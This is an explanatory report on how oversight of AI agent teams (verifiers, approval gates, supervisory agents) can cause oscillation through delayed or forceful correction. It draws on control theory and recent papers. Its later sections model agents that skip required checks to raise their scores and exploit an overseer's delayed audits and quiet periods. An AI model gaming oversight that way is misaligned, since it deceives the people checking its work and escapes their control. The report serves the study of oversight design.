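# Whether Oversight Mechanisms Can Destabilise the Systems They Monitor

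## How an overseer becomes part of the system it watches

An oversight mechanism is anything that observes a system, judges its behaviour and can act on the system. It may be a person, a computer program or another AI model. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies attach oversight mechanisms to agents because agents sometimes take wrong actions that nobody can undo. Regulators ask for oversight too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that human oversight is a primary safeguard in the European Union's AI Act, under which the overseer should be able to step in and override the system.

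An overseer is outside the system it watches only while it does not intervene. Once it returns a correction, refuses an action or stops a run, the system's next state depends partly on the overseer, and what the overseer sees next depends partly on what it did before. The two form one larger system, which can behave badly even when each part does its job. How often this happens with AI agents, and how much it matters, is in dispute.

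### Observing, judging, acting

A verifier is an agent that checks other agents' claims. It reads a claim (it observes), compares the claim with evidence (it judges) and sends back a correction (it acts). If it only logged its verdict, it would be a passive monitor, and the other agents would behave as they would without it. Sending the correction is an intervention that closes a feedback loop, in which a system's output comes back to it as input. Overseers try to provide negative feedback, which discourages deviation from some reference state, while positive feedback encourages it.

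*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of acting on a prediction that an agent was about to fail. One undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other left the action in place and added a message warning that failure was likely. The warning is a very slight intervention that looks close to mere monitoring, but it still closes the feedback loop because the agent reads it before choosing its next step.

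It is not always obvious where the system ends and the overseer begins. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can draw the line and the inspector as two separate things, or as one system with a person inside it, and the choice can affect how the organisation runs the line. (They also prefer a narrower vocabulary, in which "control" prevents failures and "oversight" mostly detects and remedies them. Mitchell and colleagues count monitoring, intervening and overriding all as oversight, and that wider sense is the convenient one here.)

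An inspector's effect on stability depends on whether the inspector's actions change what the inspector later sees. An inspector who only throws faulty parts into a bin creates no feedback loop, but one who also resets the machine after each fault does, because the reset affects the next parts to be inspected. Overseeing an AI agent is usually like resetting the machine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as working in a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. A refusal is one such outcome, so the agent can plan its next attempt around it. This loop can form even if neither the overseer nor the agent had feedback beforehand, since joining two systems without feedback is enough to make one that has it, as the forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out.

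Two overseers with equally good judgement can still differ in correction strength, delay and cadence. Correction strength, also called gain or dose, is the size of the correction an overseer makes for a given error. It is easy to define when the error is a number and much harder when the correction is a paragraph of English, so experimenters use proxies such as milder and more forceful instructions to the verifier. Delay is the time between the state the overseer observed and the moment its correction takes effect. Cadence is how often the overseer checks and the rule that decides when.

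An overseer's cadence, or how often it checks, is easy to confuse with its delay, or how long it takes to answer. A reviewer who checks an agent's work once an hour and answers within a minute has a slow cadence and a short delay. A verifier that checks every message, but answers only after the agents have sent five more, has the fastest possible cadence and a long delay.

### A correction that arrives one step late

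Let x be an error: how far a system is from where it should be, with zero meaning exactly right. At every step an overseer subtracts some multiple b of the error it observed, but its information is one step old. The rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − b·x(t−1)

Here b is the correction strength, the delay is one step, and the overseer checks at every step. The error starts at 1 for two steps in a row, and the table shows how it changes after that for three values of b.

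| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.625 | 1 | −4.4375 |

With b = 0.5, the error oscillates around zero and gradually shrinks. Every four steps, its sign reverses and its size falls to a quarter of what it was. With b = 1, the error repeats the cycle 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 forever.

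In the b = 1 row, the error is zero at step 2, so the overseer should do nothing. But it is working from the reading of 1 it took at step 1, so it subtracts 1 and drives the error to −1. At step 3 it works from the step 2 reading of zero, so it leaves the error at −1 when it should correct it. Each correction is right for the state the overseer saw. Without the delay, b = 1 would be ideal, because it would remove the whole error in one step and the error would stay at zero.

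Oscillation is repeated swinging past the resting state, and it may die out, persist or grow. A system is stable if it returns to its resting state after a disturbance. This system is therefore stable at b = 0.5, though it oscillates for a while, and unstable at b = 1.5. For this delay, it loses stability at b = 1, the critical strength. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies a network version of the same rule as a model of verification among language-model agents, and gives a general formula in which longer delays lower the critical strength.

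An example from the physics review *Self-oscillation* (2011) helps show why lateness does this. A weight hangs on a spring, and part of the restoring force depends on where the weight was a moment ago. As the weight passes its resting point, the late part of the force has not yet changed direction, so it briefly pushes the weight away from that point. Feedback that is negative with respect to the old position is therefore positive with respect to the present one for part of each swing.

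A stable system can still settle at a wrong answer. Suppose we add a constant push of 0.1 per step to the rule, to represent an agent that keeps repeating a falsehood. The error then settles where correction and push balance, at 0.1/b, instead of at zero. The system is stable at both b = 0.5 and b = 0.8, but the error settles at 0.2 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. A stronger correction is tempting because it reduces this error, but it is also risky because it brings the system closer to its critical strength.

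This analysis concerns a single number, but agents exchange text. Itkin says explicitly that the threshold is a property of the equation, and that separate evidence is needed to show that real verification follows it.

### The governors of steam engines

Engineers first ran into the problem with steam engines. The centrifugal governor, which James Watt's firm began fitting to its engines at the end of the 1780s, has two metal balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and narrow the steam valve. When a heavier load slows it, the balls drop and the valve opens. By 1868 England alone had about 75,000 Watt governors, according to Ball and Holmes in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos*. Under some conditions a governor would amplify a disturbance and make the engine's speed rise and fall repeatedly, which engineers called hunting.

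Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes another fault in early governors. As in the last example, the system settled at the wrong point: after a change of load, the engine ran at a slightly wrong speed and stayed there. Designers who tried to remove this error often ran into instability instead. Astronomers used governors to keep telescopes turning with the sky, and in 1840 the Astronomer Royal, George Biddell Airy, showed mathematically that such a device could become unstable.

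The physicist James Clerk Maxwell took up the question in 1868, prompted by an electrical experiment in which a coil had to spin at constant speed. In *On Governors*, he identified four things a disturbance can do. It may grow steadily, shrink steadily, or oscillate with growing or shrinking swings, and only the two shrinking cases are acceptable in a good governor. He wrote that increasing a governor's power makes disturbances subside faster, but that there is generally a limit beyond which the machine goes into "an oscillating and jerking motion" that grows until the governor can move no further.

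Maxwell could point to a real case, a governor with adjustable power built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Each adjustment made regulation quicker, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk. The lag came from the way the governor worked, not from a delay built into it. The brake kept tightening as long as the shaft ran too fast, so it was tightest just as the shaft returned to the proper speed.

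Maxwell's remedy was to attach the moving part to a weight hung in a thick liquid, whose drag damped the swings. Ball and Holmes similarly find that the flyball design runs steadily only if friction exceeds a critical value. Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally focused on how they intended a governor to act and generally overlooked the other motions it could fall into.

### Four complaints about oversight

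People who say that oversight does harm may mean any of four things, and they often run them together.

The simplest complaint about oversight is that it takes time. A verifier has to read a claim, find evidence and write an answer, and a human reviewer has to interrupt other work. A second complaint is that oversight misses errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make mistakes at rates and in patterns that a review of their outputs does not catch, and that users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. A third is that oversight lowers average performance. Vasudev and colleagues found that one model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points when a critic (a verifier that judges a run in progress) intervened. The last is that oversight makes behaviour unstable, so that a system that would have settled down keeps oscillating or diverges.

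Only this last complaint is about destabilisation in the strict sense. An agent that steadily completes 50 tasks in every hundred under oversight, and 60 without it, performs worse under oversight but is not unstable. A system can also be unstable without its average performance falling. In the b = 1 example, the errors over one full cycle add up to zero, so anyone who averaged them would conclude that the system was flawless. A change in average performance, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about stability. This report covers average performance as well as instability because much of the debate is about it.

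The complaints connect in one respect. Time spent on checking becomes the kind of delay that matters for stability only if the system keeps changing during the check. An agent that halts until it receives a verdict loses time, but the verdict still fits its current state. Pausing one agent in a team, however, leaves the others running.

### A team of agents with a verifier and an approval gate

Reid and colleagues describe a current agent as a language model inside two layers of ordinary software. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and may include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. A multi-agent system joins several such agents, often under an orchestrator that manages their work.

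One example is an organisation that processes claims with a pipeline of agents, all under its own control. Suppose it is an insurer. One agent extracts the facts from a customer's claim, another checks them against the policy, and a payments agent proposes a sum. A verifier reads the agents' messages to one another, looks up evidence and sends back corrections. The proposal goes through an approval gate before the insurer pays, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes as the standard safety measure across agent frameworks. Software classifies each proposed action and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. Some designs also place supervisory agents, which can flag anomalies and suspend work, between the worker agents and the human operators.

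Now suppose the payments agent proposes £1,000 too much. The verifier spots the error and looks for the relevant clause. Meanwhile, the policy agent raises the same point, and the payments agent takes off £1,000. Then the verifier's correction arrives, and the payments agent takes off another £1,000. This corresponds to the b = 1 row of the table, except that a capable language model might notice that the correction refers to a figure it has already changed, and ignore it. The equation doesn't include that possibility, so experiments are needed to find out how far the arithmetic applies to language models.

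The supervisory layer creates a problem that the steam engine did not have. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervisory models are the same kind of thing as the agents they watch, and can share those agents' biases and join the same feedback loops. If several supervisors come to agree with one another's judgements, they may also fail together.

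Writers on such systems take five positions. Itkin's work on verification supports the view that a team's beliefs can oscillate when corrections are too strong for their delay. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) attributes the instability to agents that respond immediately to an overseer's out-of-date signal. These agents exploit the overseer's quiet periods, which produces cycles of misbehaviour and crackdown. Vasudev and colleagues hold that interventions disrupt work that would have succeeded, so even an accurate critic can do more harm than good. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm is to human overseers, whose skill and attention decline with extended use of the systems they review. The fifth position, opposed to the other four, is that too little oversight is the greater danger because, as Reid and colleagues stress,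 failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach.

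## The case that late, forceful correction causes oscillation

The number x in the earlier example stood for a whole system. A team of agents has many beliefs, and the agents influence one another as well as responding to the verifier. This mutual influence could steady the team, because an agent with well-informed neighbours drops some of its errors without the verifier's help, or it could add a second source of instability. Itkin's paper on delayed verification examines both possibilities in a simple model of a debate. It appeared in June 2026, and a revision in September 2026 corrected several of its claims.

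### The update rule

Each agent holds a belief about one claim, and the belief is a single number, such as an estimate of a quantity. Its error is the belief minus the truth. Some agents, the correctors, have verified evidence and always hold the true value, so their error is zero. The others are free agents, and they update in rounds. For free agent i the rule is

e_i(t+1) = e_i(t) + η·Σ_j [e_j(t) − e_i(t)] − ηκ·e_i(t−δ) + η·g_i

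- e_i(t) is the agent's error in round t.
- η·Σ_j [e_j(t) − e_i(t)] is the debate. The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, and the agent closes a fraction η of its gap to each of them. A neighbouring corrector has an error of zero, so it draws the agent towards the truth.
- −ηκ·e_i(t−δ) is the verifier's correction. The verifier read the agent's claim δ rounds ago and looked up evidence, and its answer takes effect only now. The number κ sets how hard it pulls.
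- η·g_i is a constant push from faulty agents, which hold a fixed wrong belief.

Itkin writes this for all free agents at once as e(t+1) = (I − ηL)e(t) − ηκe(t−δ) + ηg. Here e(t) lists the errors, I is the identity matrix, and L, the grounded Laplacian matrix, records the links among free agents and from free agents to correctors.

The truth reaches agents through correctors, which act promptly but only on their neighbours, and through the verifier, which acts on every free agent but late. Each round, the verifier subtracts a share ηκ of an old error. This share is the b of the earlier example, so from here on b = ηκ is the correction strength.

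### Splitting the network into separate equations

A network of interacting agents with a delay looks hard to analyse, but it comes apart into pieces that each involve one variable. Two free agents, A and B, are enough to see how. Suppose that every round each of them moves a fifth of the way towards the other and a tenth of the way towards a corrector. Leaving out faulty agents, A's error follows

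e_A(t+1) = e_A(t) + 0.2[e_B(t) − e_A(t)] − 0.1e_A(t) − b·e_A(t−δ)

and B's follows the same equation with the letters swapped. If we average the two equations, the terms for A and B moving towards each other cancel. The average error m then follows

m(t+1) = 0.9m(t) − b·m(t−δ)

If we subtract one equation from the other instead, the gap d between the two agents follows

d(t+1) = 0.5d(t) − b·d(t−δ)

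The first equation contains only the average and the second only the gap, so we can solve them separately.

Larger networks split in the same way. A network of n free agents has n patterns of error, each of which keeps its shape while it grows or shrinks. (Mathematically they are the eigenvectors of L.) Without faulty agents, every pattern follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − b·x(t−δ)

where a is the fraction of the pattern that survives one round of debate without the verifier. It equals 1 − ημ, with μ the eigenvalue that belongs to the pattern. The team is stable only if all n equations are stable. The split depends on the verifier applying the same strength to every agent. Itkin notes that unequal strengths generally destroy it.

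### The critical strength

The limiting case is a = 1, a pattern that debate does nothing to reduce. At the critical strength, such an error swings for ever without growing or shrinking. Suppose it has size 1 and advances through its cycle by an angle θ each round. Over one round it then changes by an amount that itself swings with size 2·sin(θ/2). The correction is the only thing changing the error, and the correction swings with size b, so b = 2·sin(θ/2). The correction also has to arrive at the right moment in the cycle, and the smallest b that meets both conditions has θ = π/(2δ+1). The critical strength is therefore

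2·sin(π/(4δ+2))

and a full swing takes 4δ+2 rounds.

| Delay in rounds | Critical strength | Rounds per swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

The first row is the six-step cycle from the earlier example. With no delay, the limit would be 2, because a strength between 1 and 2 makes the error overshoot, but by less each time. A delay of five rounds cuts the limit to a seventh of that. Itkin also proves that once the system loses stability, increasing the strength never restores it. But every delay leaves some safe range of strengths, so the model is not an argument against verification itself.

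Debate raises the limit when it removes part of the error on its own. For a delay of two rounds, the critical strength is

(√(a²+4) − a)/2

For the average error of A and B, a is 0.9 and the limit is 0.647. For the gap between them, a is 0.5 and the limit is 0.781. (A delay of one round is an exception: the limit is 1 for any a between 0 and 1.)

Suppose b = 0.7, which lies between those two limits. The gap between agent A's and agent B's beliefs shrinks towards zero, but their average belief swings further and further to either side of the truth. Anyone who judged the team's stability by how much its members disagreed would wrongly think it was settling down.

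The slowest pattern, the one with the largest a, sets the limit for the whole team, provided that agents do not overshoot when they move towards their neighbours. For A and B, this pattern is the shared error, because neither can learn from the other that both are wrong. In any connected team, all the free agents err in the same direction in the slowest pattern, and the error tends to be largest among those furthest from a corrector. Adding correctors never slows this pattern and usually speeds it up, which allows a stronger verifier.

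### Remaining error against stability margin

Someone might still set the strength near the limit because, as in the earlier example, a stronger correction reduces the error left by a constant push. If faulty agents push a pattern by p each round, its error settles at p/(1 − a + b). The table gives the average error of A and B when the delay is two rounds and the push is 0.1. The last column shows how long a disturbance takes to halve.

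| Correction strength b | Remaining error | Rounds to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 6.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 32 |
| 0.65 | does not settle | disturbances grow |

A little verification reduces both error and recovery time. Beyond that, more verification still reduces error but lengthens recovery, and each further reduction in error adds more recovery time than the last. Raising verification from 0.45 to 0.60 lowers error by 0.04 but makes the team take nearly five times as long to recover from a disturbance, and at 0.65 the team never recovers.

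The formula for the remaining error does not include the delay. A designer who tunes the verifier by watching where the team settles will therefore see the error fall with every increase in strength, with no sign that the limit is near. Measuring how long the team takes to recover would provide that warning.

The trade-off is less severe if the designer can also improve the network. Itkin shows that the total remaining error is at most the size of the faulty push divided by μ_min + κ, where μ_min belongs to the slowest pattern. That pattern therefore limits both the verifier's strength and the team's guaranteed accuracy, and correctors that speed it up raise both limits.

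### Delayed messages between agents

So far the agents have read one another's current beliefs, and only the verifier has been late. Agents' messages can be late too, for instance when an agent is in the middle of a long task and reads its messages afterwards. If messages take d rounds, each pattern follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − p·x(t−d) − b·x(t−δ)

where p = ημ is now the strength of the debate (the symbol no longer means the faulty push).

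Setting b to zero removes the verifier. The remaining equation is the one we began with, but with debate in the verifier's place, so debate also has a critical strength. At a message delay of two rounds, the critical strength is 0.618, and Itkin's example exceeds it with p = 20/27, or about 0.741. The error then swings once every nine or ten rounds, and each swing is about 65% larger than the one before, even without a verifier. An engineer who sees a team of agents oscillate therefore cannot assume that oversight is the cause, and weakening the verifier might not help.

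If an agent averages its own *present* belief with its neighbours' old ones, the result always lies within the range of beliefs the agents already held, so the swings cannot grow. In the equation above, an agent instead adjusts its present belief according to the gap between its neighbours' old beliefs and its own old belief, so it can correct for the same gap several times. The June version of the paper blamed the corrector alone, on the grounds that delayed averaging converges whatever the delay, but this is true only of the first kind of averaging. It is an empirical question which kind is closer to what a language model does when it reads a stale message.

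When messages and corrections are both delayed by δ rounds, the system is stable only if the sum of debate (p) and verification (b) stays below 2·sin(π/(4δ+2)). At a delay of two rounds, this limit is about 0.618, so a pattern with p = 0.4 requires b to stay below 0.218. The June version concluded that equal delays are the worst arrangement, but the September revision drops this claim, which fails for p = 0.05 and b = 0.5. With these values, the system is stable if messages and corrections each take two rounds, because the total of 0.55 is below the limit. If messages arrive at once and corrections take four rounds, the limit on b falls to about 0.37 and the system is unstable.

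### The older delay margin

Control engineers had studied agreement under delay long before anyone joined language models into teams. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), considered networks of simple devices that try to agree on a value. Their network has no verifier and no true answer. Time runs continuously, and each device adjusts its value in proportion to its gaps from its neighbours, which it sees τ seconds late. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the central result: the devices reach agreement from every starting point if and only if

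τ < π/(2λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, the matrix of links without any correctors. This bound is the delay margin.

Itkin describes the critical strength as the counterpart of this margin for a system that moves in rounds. The two agree when delays are long. The older result requires strength multiplied by delay to stay below π/2, about 1.57. In Itkin's limiting case, the product at the critical strength is 1 for a delay of one round, 1.42 for five rounds and 1.49 for ten, and it approaches π/2 as the delay grows.

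The two models differ over which pattern of error becomes unstable first. In Olfati-Saber and Murray's network, every influence is late, so the strongest influences overshoot first and the fastest pattern is the first to become unstable. In Itkin's basic model, only the verifier is late. Prompt debate stabilises the fast patterns, so the slowest one becomes unstable first. Extra links between agents can therefore destabilise Olfati-Saber and Murray's network, but in Itkin's model they do no harm, and may help, unless they are so strong that agents overshoot one another.

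Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that networks with hubs, meaning members with very many links, tolerate little delay. Ten devices in a ring have λ = 4, which gives a margin of 0.39 seconds. If one device is linked to each of the other nine, λ is 10 and the margin is 0.16 seconds. An orchestrator that exchanges messages with every worker agent is a hub in this sense. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also analysed a formation of six vehicles with delayed responses, which became unstable when one vehicle started to use more information, namely its position relative to one further vehicle.

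Delays in real networks are seldom all equal. Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate's *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* extended the analysis to delays that differ between links and delays that change over time. They found that with constant but unequal delays, if the delay between two of the agents is zero, agreement may survive however long the other delays are. Knowing the longest delay in a network is therefore not enough to determine whether the network is stable.

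### Where to place correctors

Correctors reduce the remaining error and allow a stronger verifier, but the budget limits how many can be used, so their placement matters. In this part of the analysis, Itkin models a corrector as pulling one agent towards the truth with a finite force rather than holding it there. A greedy rule places each corrector where it most reduces a certain score, given those already placed, until the budget runs out.

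The score is the network's *coherence*, which is the sum of 1/m over all the patterns, where m is the total force pulling a pattern back to zero, including the verifier and the correctors. A lower value is better. Each corrector lowers coherence by less than it would have if added earlier. This property, submodularity, guarantees that the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with the same number of correctors.

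Itkin tested the greedy rule on a chain of three tightly knit groups of five agents. Eight correctors chosen by this rule cut the score from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most links and 2.5 for choosing at random. The greedy rule's first choices were the agents that joined the groups and the best-connected members within them. Its advantage over random choice is small here, perhaps because more than half the agents became correctors.

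Coherence is a proxy for what a designer would care about. If faults strike at random, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of 1/m², not of 1/m, and the two sums can rank placements differently. Suppose one placement gives three patterns 1/m values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. The second has the better (lower) coherence, 1.4 against 1.5, but its expected squared error is 44% larger because squaring gives more weight to the one large value. The June version treated coherence as average error, and the revision says that the guarantee does not extend to mean-square error.

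The guarantee also does not cover stability. In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, a follow-up on budgets for correctors, Itkin (2026) notes that submodularity fails for the strength of the slowest pattern, which sets the limit on verification. A greedy placement might do well on coherence but leave that limit lower than another placement would. Itkin has also not tested the placement rule on teams of language models, so there is no evidence yet on how it affects their accuracy.

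The follow-up also compares buying a few strong correctors with buying many moderate ones. In a network where everyone is linked to everyone else, spreading the budget evenly is best if each extra unit of money buys less corrective strength than the last. Concentrating the budget on one corrector is better only if returns increase steeply.

Itkin tested which case holds in practice by giving Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, some evidence and two candidate answers, and measuring how well they picked the supported one. Returns diminished for checking facts and mathematics, but increased for tracing what code does. The advice to use many moderate verifiers therefore depends on the task, and it also rests on the same substitute measure.

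### A simulation with a saturating verifier

Everything above assumes that a verifier responds to an error of 100 with a hundred times the force it applies to an error of 1. Itkin relaxed this assumption in a computer simulation by replacing the error in the correction term with its hyperbolic tangent, so that the verifier corrects small errors almost in proportion to their size and large ones with a capped force. Eight free agents on a random network debated under this verifier while one faulty agent added a small push.

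| Delay in rounds | Predicted limit on b | Strength b at which lasting oscillation began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.017 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.457 | 0.464 |

(Itkin reports these strengths as values of κ, and the table multiplies them by the step size η.) At every delay, oscillation began at 1.017 times the predicted limit. For the two longer delays, the predicted limit is slightly higher than in the limiting case because debate removes some of the error. The errors settled below the limit and kept swinging above it. For a delay of two rounds, each swing took 9.38 rounds, compared with a predicted 9.72.

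In the June version, Itkin attributed the 1.7% excess to the steadying effect of the capped correction, but it is hard to see why that effect should be identical at all three delays. In the revision, Itkin says only that onset agrees with the prediction to within the spacing between the correction strengths tested. The simulation mainly checks the algebra, since a capped correction behaves like the linear one when errors are small. It is no evidence about language models, which Itkin tested separately.

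### Assumptions of the model

The thresholds are exact for the update rule, so the argument depends on how closely a team of agents follows that rule. Under the rule, agents respond in proportion to what they read, but a language model might ignore a small correction and accept a large one in full. To apply the threshold to such a system, a researcher would first have to find its resting state and measure how strongly the agents react to small errors around it.

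The model also assumes that influence is reciprocal, so that A moves towards B as readily as B moves towards A. This is reasonable for a debate among equals but not for a pipeline. In the insurer's team described earlier, facts pass from the extraction agent to the policy agent to the payments agent, and little comes back. Itkin places strictly one-way pipelines outside the model. With one-way influence, the patterns may not separate cleanly, and a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades, even in a stable system. The thresholds are therefore not guaranteed to err on the safe side for such pipelines.

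The model assumes a fixed delay and a verifier with no memory, and these assumptions matter a good deal. The overshoot in the earlier example happened because the verifier corrected an old error without allowing for the correction it had already sent. If it recorded the corrections still on their way and subtracted them from the old reading, it could work out the present error exactly in this simple model, and the critical strength would return to 2. A real verifier would have to guess how far the agents had complied. Correcting less often is another way to avoid acting twice on the same error.

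Errors in the model can also lie on either side of the truth, as when an estimate of a quantity is too high or too low. On many factual questions, though, an answer can be closer to the truth or further away but can't overshoot it. In the revision, Itkin shows that this rules out oscillation only when nothing keeps pushing the agents away from the truth, a condition missing from the argument in the June version. With a constant push of 1, a correction strength of 1 and a delay of one round, an error that can never go below zero repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

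Finally, the verifier is late but never wrong. In Itkin's follow-up, each corrector instead pulls towards a belief with its own error. Stronger correction suppresses the agents' faults but also passes the correctors' errors on to them, so there is a best strength even without delay. Suppose that a pattern returns to zero at rate 1 when left alone, that faults have a variance of 1 and that the correctors' errors have a variance of 0.25. The expected squared error is 1 with no correction, falls to 0.20 at a strength of 4, and then rises towards 0.25 as the strength increases without limit. The best strength is lower when the correctors are less reliable.

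## The case that agents reacting to the overseer cause cycles

The agents in the delayed-verification model gain nothing by being wrong and accept every correction they receive. Other agents benefit from the behaviour the overseer discourages, so they watch the overseer and adjust to it.

Suppose the insurer described earlier runs hundreds of payments agents and scores them on how many claims they finish, so an agent can raise its score by skipping a slow evidence check. The insurer tightens its approval gate when an audit finds many skipped checks and relaxes it when an audit finds few. If the audits are out of date, the gate can be lax while shortcuts are spreading and strict after they have stopped. Itkin's May 2026 paper on delayed repression models this kind of situation with an equation and then with simulated agents.

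### A population that responds to old alarms

Let x be the share of agents that deviate, for example by skipping checks. It changes at the rate

x'(t) = x(t)·(1 − x(t))·[a − C·p(x(t−Δ))]

- a is what an agent gains by deviating instead of conforming.
- C is what a punishment costs the agent.
- p is the probability that the overseer punishes a deviating agent. It depends on the share of deviating agents Δ time units ago.
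- x(1 − x) makes the share change slowly when nearly all agents already behave alike.

This is a replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory in which more successful strategies spread. The term in brackets is the net advantage of deviating, so the number of agents that deviate rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

The punishment probability follows an S-shaped curve, p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x_c))). It equals one half at the threshold x_c, and the response sharpness k sets how steeply it rises there. With a low k, the overseer punishes gradually more as more agents deviate, while with a high k it punishes almost no one below the threshold and nearly everyone above it.

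The share stops changing when the bracket is zero, which means that p(x*) = a/C. Deviation does not disappear at this resting point. It settles at the level where the expected punishment cancels the gain. In Itkin's worked case, a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and the threshold is 0.72, so the overseer has to punish with probability 2/7. The curve reaches that probability at

x* = 0.72 + ln(2/5)/10 ≈ 0.63

At the resting point, 63% of the agents deviate. Itkin chose these values to put the resting point well away from 0 and 1, and they are not estimates for any real institution.

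### Deriving the critical delay

Now move the share slightly away from its resting point and let u be the difference. The factor x(1 − x) changes a little, but it multiplies a bracket that is zero at rest, so for small disturbances we can ignore that change. The punishment probability changes by p'(x*)·u(t−Δ), where p'(x*) is the slope of the curve at the resting point. This leaves

u'(t) = −b·u(t−Δ), where b = C·x*(1 − x*)·p'(x*)

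Here b is the correction strength. With no delay, the disturbance simply dies away, so any instability in this model comes from the delay.

At the critical delay, a disturbance again swings at a constant size, so we can try u(t) = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt), which is the same as −ω·cos(ωt − π/2). The right-hand side of the equation becomes −b·cos(ωt − ωΔ). The two sides match at every moment if ω = b and ωΔ = π/2, so the critical delay is

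Δ_c = π/(2b)

(Some longer delays match too, but the system loses stability before the delay gets that long.) This is the delay margin of Olfati-Saber and Murray's networks, with b in place of λ.

A full cycle takes 2π/ω, which is four times the delay, so the punishment arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It is heaviest when the share of deviating agents has already fallen back to its resting level. The brake on Jenkin's governor had the same fault.

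In the worked case, the slope is 10 × 2/7 × 5/7 ≈ 2.04 and x*(1 − x*) is about 0.234. That gives b ≈ 7 × 0.234 × 2.04 ≈ 3.34 and a critical delay of about 0.47 time units. Itkin solved the full equation numerically for delays up to four times this value, and lasting cycles began at the delay the formula predicts.

### Sharpness, penalties and temptation

Putting the slope into the expression for b gives

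b = k·a·x*(1 − x*)·(1 − a/C)

A sharper response raises b because the same small rise in deviation produces a larger jump in punishment. A higher b lowers the critical delay. The formula also lets us compare other changes to the system, starting from the worked case.

| Change | Share deviating at rest | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Response twice as sharp (k = 20) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
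| Response half as sharp (k = 5) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Penalty doubled (C = 14) | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gain from deviating halved (a = 1) | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The last three changes reduce deviation by the same amount but affect stability very differently. Doubling the penalty makes the system less tolerant of delay, while halving the gain from deviating makes it more tolerant. The critical delay is exactly twice as long with the halved gain as with the doubled penalty. For the insurer, making the evidence check faster would be safer than making the gate harsher.

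The gentler response looks best here, but the table omits a drawback. When only 40% of agents deviate, an overseer with k = 5 already punishes them with probability 0.17, compared with 0.04 for k = 10. The gentler response also lowers deviation at rest only because the resting point is below the threshold, and it would raise deviation at rest if the gain were more than half the penalty.

An all-or-nothing rule, such as one that halts stock-market trading after a fixed price fall, is the other extreme. In this model, the critical delay for such a rule is zero, so any delay produces cycles. The cycles may be small, because the share can overshoot the threshold only by as much as it can change before the overseer's response arrives.

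### Why the cycles stay bounded

The simplified equation for u predicts that swings grow without limit once the delay passes its critical value. In the full model the swings are bounded, because x is a share and stays between 0 and 1. A further question is whether the system starts with small swings or jumps straight to large ones when the delay passes that value.

Itkin proves that just above the critical delay, the share settles into a cycle of nearly zero size, which grows smoothly as the delay increases. This is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. The proof covers every S-shaped response of the kind described above that has a resting point between 0 and 1, and Itkin checked the algebra on a grid of 54,000 parameter combinations.

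One reason is that punishment saturates. Once the overseer punishes nearly every deviating agent, a larger alarm cannot make it punish many more, so it responds proportionally less to large swings than to small ones. In Itkin's other paper, a verifier with a capped correction settled into lasting oscillation in a similar way.

Bounded cycles can still be severe. With a delay one and a half times the critical value, the sharpest responses Itkin tried produced cycles that swung between almost no deviation and almost universal deviation.

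### A simulation with 240 agents

The equation treats the population as one well-mixed mass. Itkin next simulated 240 separate agents in six communities of 40. At each step, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, which count as 0, 1 and 2 units of activity. More active agents earn more but lose more if punished. The overseer averages the agents' activity into an alarm level, giving more weight to agents that are easier to detect, and bases the probability of punishment on the alarm level from some steps earlier.

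Itkin compared these kinds of agent:

- Fixed-policy agents ignore the overseer. They choose loyal behaviour 65% of the time, moderate 27% and radical 8%.
- Reactive agents follow a threshold rule. They respond to the delayed alarm, to their neighbours and to whether they are currently under punishment, and they keep no memory from one step to the next.
- Learning agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. They distinguish 36 situations, and 8% of the time they act at random in order to explore.

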